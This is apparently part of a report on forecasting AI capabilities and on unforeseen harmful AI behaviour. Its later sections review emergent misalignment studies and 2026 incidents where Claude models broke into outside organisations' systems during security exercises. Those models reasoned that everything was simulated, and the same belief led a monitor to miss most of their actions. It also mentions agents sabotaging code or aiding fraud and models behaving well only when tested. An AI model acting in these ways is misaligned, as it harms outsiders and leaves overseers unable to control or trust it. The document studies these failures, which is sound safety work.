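Human forecasters can use information that curves don't contain, such as rumours of a new technique, but they have still predicted AI progress poorly in some cases. Steinhardt organised a 2021 competition in which forecasters underestimated language models. They expected the best score on MATH, a set of competition maths problems, to rise from 6.9% to 12.7% by June 2022, but Google's Minerva reached 50.3%. On MMLU, they expected 57.1% and the best model scored 67.5%.

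Google trained Minerva further on scientific and mathematical text, had it write out its reasoning, and took the most common answer from many attempts. Someone who had forecast exactly how much compute developers would use for pretraining would still have missed much of the resulting improvement.

Forecasters underestimated AI's progress in mathematics again three years later. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, who had done unusually well on earlier questions, gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI specialists gave 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. A single event can't prove that a low probability was wrong, but both the Olympiad result and the 2022 scores exceeded expectations.

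A forecast from a simple trend in general capability would have been more accurate, though also too low. At the rate that Ho and colleagues estimated in late 2025, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have risen by about 17 points between GPT-5's release in August 2025 and November 2026. It rose by 24, so the trend would have predicted about 70% of the improvement. Gemini 4 Argon also beat the trend on Google's own index.

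Errors in estimating the rate of progress matter much more over longer periods. Genewein and colleagues warn that if growth is exponential, the range of plausible outcomes widens so quickly that the middle forecast may not help with decisions. For example, after five years, effective compute would be about 3,000 times larger if it grew fivefold a year, but 3.2 million times larger if it grew twentyfold a year.

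### Predictable averages and unpredictable parts

Average scores are easier to forecast than individual scores because some errors cancel out. If forecasts for 40 tests each have a typical error of 10 points, and the errors are independent, their average will typically be off by only about 1.6 points. Gadre and colleagues predicted average performance over a group of tasks from runs that used a twentieth of the compute, even though Lourie and colleagues found that most individual tasks in the same results were irregular. Errors with a common cause don't cancel, however. For example, a new training method that helps with all kinds of reasoning would push many scores above the forecast at once.

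A small error in forecasting the average can also mean a large error on one test. Scores on FrontierMath's hardest tier rose from less than 10% to 88% between models about 12.5 index points apart, which implies a slope of at least 8 in the index's formula. On a test that steep, a model expected to score 50% would score about 91% if its general capability turned out to be seven index points higher than expected, compared with 57% on a test with a slope of 1.

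Forecasts can also overestimate a model, as with GPT-6.2 Astra's poor results at choosing between research proposals. General capability therefore seems fairly predictable a year or so ahead, but some of the specific abilities that make it up are not. A safety team usually needs to know about a specific ability, such as whether the next model can break into a well-defended network.

### Why forecasts have become harder to make and check

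In 2023, a forecast of a model's performance after pretraining was also a reasonable forecast of the finished model's performance. OpenAI found that GPT-4 did about equally well on the multiple-choice parts of exams before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback. A pretraining forecast is no longer enough, because later stages of training now add much of a model's reasoning skill.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used results from about 7,000 models to estimate the highest score that developers could realistically reach with a given amount of pretraining compute. For each of six benchmarks, they drew an S-shaped curve that should lie above 98% of the models. At 10^24 operations, for example, the curve gives 83% on a test of following instructions and 54% on hard mathematics problems. Before post-training,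 models were far below the curve on these two tests but already close to it on a test of broad knowledge.

Zhang and colleagues then checked whether a curve fitted to older models still held for newer ones. On four benchmarks, the share of newer models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. On mathematics, newer models kept scoring above the curve, so the same amount of pretraining led to better results as methods improved. The test was easier than forecasting a much larger model, because each later group covered only the following three months and the team compared only models within the earlier group's range of compute. Even a flat line that ignored compute had an average error of 3.6 points, compared with 2.2 for the S-shaped curve.

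Loss on ordinary text has become a poor guide for similar reasons. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* compared 18 reasoning models from six families on difficult benchmarks. Ranking the models by their loss on web text gave an average correlation of only 0.36 with their order on the benchmarks, where 1 is a perfect match. Ranking them by a combination of measures based on expert solutions gave 0.81.

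Gains from reinforcement learning may also follow regular curves. "The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs" (Devvrit Khatri and colleagues, 2025) showed that performance in one large run followed an S-shaped curve extrapolated from earlier results. But the study measured performance on problems of the same kind as those in training, so it doesn't show how such training affects other skills, where unforeseen abilities could appear.

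Tools and test-time compute also make forecasting harder, because the same trained model can score differently depending on how long it may reason, which programs it can run and how many copies work together. People may improve any of these after release, so a forecast made before training would have to specify them all or predict how users will change them.

Outsiders also have less information to forecast with. Citing competition and safety, OpenAI left GPT-4's size, training compute and details of its data out of its report on the model, so nobody outside the company could repeat the forecast.

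A published score can be hard to compare with a forecast if the model was trained on questions from the benchmark. OpenAI found that it had accidentally included parts of BIG-bench in GPT-4's training data, so it left that benchmark out of its results. It had deliberately included some of the training problems from GSM8K, so GPT-4's score of 92% on that benchmark does not show what scaling alone would have achieved.

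OpenAI said in 2023 that it planned to register predictions for a range of abilities before starting large training runs, and hoped this would become a common goal in the field. Few developers have published such forecasts since. Some may have good ones internally, but outsiders can't check how often those forecasts are wrong.

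## From unforeseen abilities to unforeseen behaviour and catastrophic risk

Forecasts of test scores concern what a model can do. A catastrophe would also require someone to misuse a dangerous ability before the model's developer has found it and guarded against it, or the model to do harm that nobody asked for. Evidence on harmful behaviour is newer than evidence on abilities, and much of it dates from 2025 and 2026.

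### Emergent misalignment

In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that training a model to behave badly in one way could make it hostile in general. They called this emergent misalignment (a misaligned model acts against its developers' intentions). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw, then asked it about other subjects. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes how such a model praises dictators and recommends crimes. Betley's team judged that 20% of the model's answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, but only 6% of its answers to 48 questions registered in advance. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the team chose the eight because they produced interesting behaviour, so the lower figure is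 the better guide.

Training on secure code did not have this effect. Training on the flawed code also had little effect outside programming if the requests said the code was for a security course. The flawed code was nearly identical with or without this stated purpose, so the difference probably came from what the answers implied about the person giving them. A programmer who hides flaws from a client is malicious, unlike one who supplies them for a lesson.

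Few experts seem to have expected this. Owain Evans, who led the research, says that before publication his team showed other researchers a list of possible results that included the real ones, and those researchers rated the real ones highly surprising.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI with bad advice on eight other subjects, including health, law and personal finance. After training on wrong advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. Training on correct advice about the same subjects did not have this effect. The team also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, in which the model saw no bad answers written by others and only received a higher score when it gave one itself. A score carries very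 little information, which suggests that the model already had most of what it needed to act like a malicious character.

Emergent misalignment also depends on model size. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 openly available models on insecure code, each with two random seeds, and only two, with 235 billion and 671 billion parameters, became consistently misaligned. Across all the models they tested, larger ones tended to show a stronger effect (a correlation of 0.67). But the apparent threshold of about 200 billion parameters applies to insecure code. Other harmful training data has produced emergent misalignment in models with 14 billion parameters.

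Betley's control may not work at that smaller size. When Nadaf trained a 14-billion-parameter model on the insecure code, 1.8% to 5.2% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the same code with an educational purpose. The two did differ as expected on a subtler measure of the first training step. So the original result doesn't carry over to every model, and researchers still know little about when it does.

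### Why a narrow lesson spreads

The leading explanation is that the model adopts a malicious persona. During pretraining, a model learns to imitate many kinds of writer and character, and post-training makes it play a helpful assistant. If further training then teaches it to give bad advice, a malicious character fits the new examples better than a helpful one does. The model would then express that character's views on many subjects besides code.

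Wang and colleagues looked for such characters inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into features that respond to recognisable kinds of text. Of 2.1 million features, they identified ten that strongly controlled misalignment. The most important one responded to toxic characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better.

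Nadaf found a similar structure in a model before any harmful fine-tuning. The model processed the same answer after two different prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious. Any difference in its internal activity therefore came from the description of the speaker. When Nadaf blocked the pattern of activity that differed between the two during harmful fine-tuning, the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. But the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour the training was meant to teach, so this is not yet a practical remedy.

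These characters may come from fiction and other web text. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues searched a million web documents for text that activated the relevant features and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on artificial questions and answers based on the same content did. Apparently, training a model on text about villains is not enough, and it has to be trained to respond as one. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) gives a rival account, in which harmful fine-tuning also damages the model's ability to keep different characters apart.

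Since the discovery, researchers have become better at predicting the effect. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could be used to predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic feature sometimes revealed misalignment before ordinary tests did, and that 200 harmless examples were enough to reverse the misalignment caused by insecure code. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models usually learned the coding task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early avoided the problem while keeping an average of 93% of the new skill. But developers would use these methods only if they already knew about the problem.

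Emergent misalignment is strong evidence that training can change a model's behaviour in ways nobody foresaw. It is much weaker evidence that scaling does so, because the immediate cause in each experiment was harmful data or rewards that researchers chose deliberately. "Emergent" here refers to harmful behaviour spreading from one subject to others, and has little to do with the sudden abilities that Wei and colleagues described in 2022.

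### The cybersecurity incidents of 2026

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into the systems of three outside organisations during security exercises, not deliberate experiments on misalignment. In each exercise, a model had a fictional target and a secret to find. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake gave it access. Anthropic later found a fourth case.

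At first Anthropic saw these mainly as operational failures, since the models often called their surroundings a simulation. In its September assessment, the company concluded that the models had also behaved badly. They had pursued their tasks recklessly and shown what Anthropic calls biased reasoning, interpreting evidence in ways that justified carrying on.

The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's researchers changed the evidence and reran the model from points partway through the incident. Stronger signs that the systems were real made it more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognise the same evidence as real without the earlier part of the session, so that context seems to have biased how the model read the evidence.

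Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that it had reached a real company but assumed the exercise covered that company. It continued to interact with the company's systems in about 69% of reruns. The rate fell to 23% when the researchers added a notice that access was not permitted, and to zero with a direct instruction from the operator. Better instructions would probably have prevented that incident, but they might not have been enough for Mythos 5.

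Isolating the exercises from the internet would have prevented all four incidents, but this kind of behaviour does not require faulty isolation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions in a separate test, in which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access.

Training was probably another cause, although Anthropic could not identify a single root cause. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which practised on tasks that rewarded it for accepting that it could not finish them legitimately. Anthropic released the other version, which employees found more usable, and now considers leaving those tasks out a mistake. In a later experiment, a copy trained on more of these tasks averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

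There is little sign that greater capability made the behaviour more common. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, the share of runs with at least one severely harmful action was as follows:

| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% |

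The last two are newer than Mythos 5. The percentages probably exaggerate how often models would do this in practice, because the simulation software was set up to provoke bad behaviour. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a similar improvement in tests based on an incident in which OpenAI's own models had compromised the company Hugging Face. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of runs, and the more capable Astra never did. But capability does increase the damage that reckless behaviour can cause. A weaker model with the same disposition might never have got into the outside systems.

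Anthropic had described milder forms of both faults in earlier safety documents, but it had not seen them this severe, and its tests before release did not reveal the problem. Those tests had never included an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. Anthropic found the first three incidents, which comprised six runs, by searching about 141,000 transcripts. If a behaviour occurs at that rate, a test of 1,000 randomly chosen runs has about a 96% chance of missing it. The behaviour may be common in the right conditions, but testers would have had to think of those conditions to find it in advance.

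Another concern besides hacking is that models working as agents may sabotage code or help with fraud, as leading models did in cases described by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*.

### Whether the argument contradicts itself

A critic can object that the combined argument is inconsistent, because it assumes that scaling is regular enough to lead to superintelligence but irregular enough to surprise people.

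The claims that scaling leads to superintelligence and that new abilities arrive unpredictably are consistent if average ability is predictable but individual abilities are not. Predictable loss would also make them consistent, but low loss alone is no reason to expect superintelligence. Suppose forecasters correctly predicted that the Epoch Capabilities Index would rise by about 14 points a year, but a particular hacking ability could appear up to seven points above or below the level they expected. That ability could then arrive up to six months early or late.

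The less predictable individual abilities are, the harder it is to be confident in superintelligence and the easier it is to be confident that there will be some unpleasant surprise. If superintelligence requires mastery of 20 domains, and each has an independent 95% chance of being mastered by a certain date, there is only a 36% chance that all 20 will be. If five dangerous abilities each have an independent 20% chance of arriving earlier than expected, there is a 67% chance that at least one will. Real abilities tend to improve together, so both effects would be smaller in practice.

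If developers learned to forecast abilities well, the argument could no longer rely on the claim that they will create dangerous abilities without knowing it. They could prepare safeguards before training a model, and governments could require them to. The argument would then have to rely on unforeseen behaviour, or on developers training models despite forecasts of dangerous abilities.

OpenAI partly foresaw its models' hacking ability. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (December 2025) reported that scores on a set of hacking exercises had risen from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for a later model in November. OpenAI expected the trend to continue and said it was planning as though each new model could reach the "high" level of its safety framework. By August 2026, it could no longer rule out that a model had reached the next level, "critical".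 The company had named this danger years in advance, but it learned only from testing that this model might have reached that level.

### Whether gradual progress would be safe

Foreseeing a danger helps only if developers act on the warning. Anthropic's earlier policy committed the company to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates the company's own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it can't commit to following alone. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Whether or not this is right, a developer with such a policy could see a danger coming and still go ahead. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* argues that being honest about such constraints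 is better than keeping commitments that a company won't follow, but raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own.

Gradual progress can also make it harder to tell which step goes too far. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), staff who assess a release may consider whether similar models with few safeguards are already public, in which case one more adds little risk. That is sensible for a single decision, but if every developer reasons this way, the total danger can keep growing without any release appearing to add much.

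MIRI argues that a superintelligence would very probably pursue goals, that those goals would very probably be the wrong ones, and that building such a system would be lethally dangerous. This argument does not depend on new abilities arriving unpredictably. On this view, knowing in advance when every ability would arrive would not help unless someone also learned how to give the system the right goals.

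Slow progress would still help, because developers could learn from small failures before facing large ones. Anthropic calls the incidents of 2026 "valuable warning shots", and its later models did behave better in simulations. However, lessons from weaker systems may not apply to stronger ones. The company warns that more capable models may recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts. If so, a long record of good test results would be weaker evidence of safety than it seemed.

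### How often to test and what margin to leave

A developer's testing schedule depends on how much a model's abilities can change between tests. In its first framework, from 2023, OpenAI planned to test whenever effective compute had doubled. Anthropic's policy from the same year called for tests after every fourfold increase, and at least every three months to account for improvements made after pretraining. It also called for a sixfold buffer between current models and a dangerous threshold.

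How long these increases take depends on the pace of progress. In its current policy, Anthropic illustrates ordinary progress with ninefold growth in effective compute a year, and a doubled pace with 81-fold growth. At those rates, the increases take this long:

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Twofold | Fourfold | Sixfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9-fold | 3.8 months | 7.6 months | 9.8 months |
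| 81-fold | 1.9 months | 3.8 months | 4.9 months |

In October 2024, Anthropic extended the time limit to six months and dropped the fixed buffer. Anthropic (2026) explains on its policy page that the shorter interval had led to rushed tests, and that its techniques could not give confident predictions about the buffer. The forecasts by Snell and colleagues support the second point, since they reached at most 4.3 times ahead in compute.

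Anthropic thought the missing predictions posed little risk at the time because abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale. Its decision therefore relied on one side's view in the debate about emergence. Anthropic added that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

The company now publishes a risk report every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. It also has 30 days to publish such an analysis after deciding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than earlier models. At the doubled pace, effective compute would grow ninefold in six months, which is more than the old buffer. The regular reports alone would be too infrequent, so much depends on how quickly staff notice that a new model is different.

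Google sets "alert thresholds" designed to warn staff that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. It can lower the thresholds or test more often if progress speeds up. These alerts work best for abilities that improve steadily. If a company had set an alert at 50% on OpenAI's hacking exercises and tested only the two models that Axios mentions, the score would already have been 76% when the alert went off.

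If abilities grow smoothly, developers can improve on this with more sensitive measurements. They can give partial credit, or let a model try the same task thousands of times, and set the alert at a low success rate. The margin then has to cover only the growth expected before the next test, plus the error in the forecast.

If some abilities appear suddenly, no fixed margin is safe, so developers would have to test repeatedly during training and treat each new model as potentially dangerous until they had examined it. They would also need to run the tests in a secure environment. Anthropic's incidents happened during tests for dangerous abilities, with the usual safeguards against hacking switched off, so testing more often without better isolation could have made such incidents more frequent.

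### When a test cannot rule an ability out

Repeated failure is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. A model that fails a task 100 times in a row could still have a true success rate of about 3%, because a model with that rate has about a 5% chance of failing all 100 attempts. An attacker who made another 100 attempts with such a model would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Testers can reduce the uncertainty with more attempts, but they can't be sure they have found the best way to use the model.

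In the International AI Safety Report of February 2026, Yoshua Bengio and more than 100 other experts concluded that reliable testing before release had become harder, partly because models more often distinguished tests from real use. The usual worry is that a model will behave better when it recognises a test. In the Anthropic incidents, almost the opposite happened, as Mythos 5 justified harmful actions by insisting that it was being tested. In both cases, tests can be a poor guide to how a model behaves in real use.

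Bengio's team also noted that several companies had released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Anthropic took a similar precaution over the automation of AI research. In February 2026, it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating such research, but admitted that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

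OpenAI faced a more urgent version of the problem on 7 August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out "critical" cyber ability in Astra, a model it was still developing. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit, without human help, unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from only a general goal.

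OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before release for a model at the "high" level, and also during development for one at the "critical" level. OpenAI began to apply the stricter standard before it was certain that Astra had reached the critical level. It paused the Astra work that did not yet meet the new security requirements, and extended monitoring to the model's training and testing. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached that level, so the precaution was justified in this case. Waiting for confirmation would have delayed the added protection by more than three weeks.

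This caused some delay, and OpenAI expected the added safeguards to block some legitimate work after release. It also decided its rules needed revision. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company was preparing another version of the framework.

Google's rules differ on the period before release. For models that people could misuse, Google requires safeguards on use only when it makes the model available outside the company, although it also protects the model's parameters from theft. Its separate rules for misaligned models cover high-risk internal use. The 2026 incidents suggest that the period before release deserves at least as much attention as the period after, since a model can harm outsiders before any customer has used it.

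All three companies judge most of the evidence themselves. GovAI criticises Anthropic's reports for still depending largely on self-reporting. Anthropic's policy does require outside review when a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research and the public version leaves out important information.

### Doubts about the step to catastrophe

Many people accept that models will surprise their developers but see no good reason to expect a catastrophe. In "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish what a system can do from the power it has over the world. People decide what a system may control, and they usually want evidence that it is reliable first. A system that badly misunderstood its instructions would probably fail at some minor task long before anyone trusted it with an important one.

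The incidents give this view some support. The models failed during exercises, and Anthropic found no coordination between them, no attempts to escape oversight and no goals beyond the task. Staff traced the problems and improved later models. But the models broke into outside systems that nobody had chosen to give them access to, so a system can sometimes gain more power than people grant it.

Safeguards can also fail together. When Anthropic tested one of its monitoring systems on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. The model's written reasoning had led the monitor to accept the same mistaken belief that excused the harmful actions, which was that everything was simulated. When the researchers removed that reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

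Another objection is that surprises can be good as well as bad. Biased reasoning declined across Anthropic's models before the company was closely tracking it, apparently as a side effect of other changes in training. Researchers had to train models on deliberately bad data to produce emergent misalignment, and they needed very little good data to reverse it. Wang and colleagues also found that models that had learned to cheat on realistic coding tasks did not become hostile in general, although they became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight. These findings don't show that harmful surprises will outnumber helpful ones as models improve.

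People who fear catastrophe can reply that harmful surprises don't need to outnumber pleasant ones, since one irreversible disaster would outweigh many benefits. This is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show that such a disaster is likely. To show that, they need a further argument, such as MIRI's claim that a superintelligence would almost certainly have the wrong goals. The experiments on today's models are only indirect evidence for this claim. They show that training can produce unwanted tendencies, but they don't show that a future system would keep a harmful goal through every attempt to correct it.

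Misuse requires fewer assumptions, because a model needs no goals of its own if a malicious person supplies them. Astra discovered previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. Defenders can use the same ability to find and repair flaws first, and OpenAI planned to give them access. The harm will depend partly on whether defenders can fix flaws faster than attackers can exploit them.
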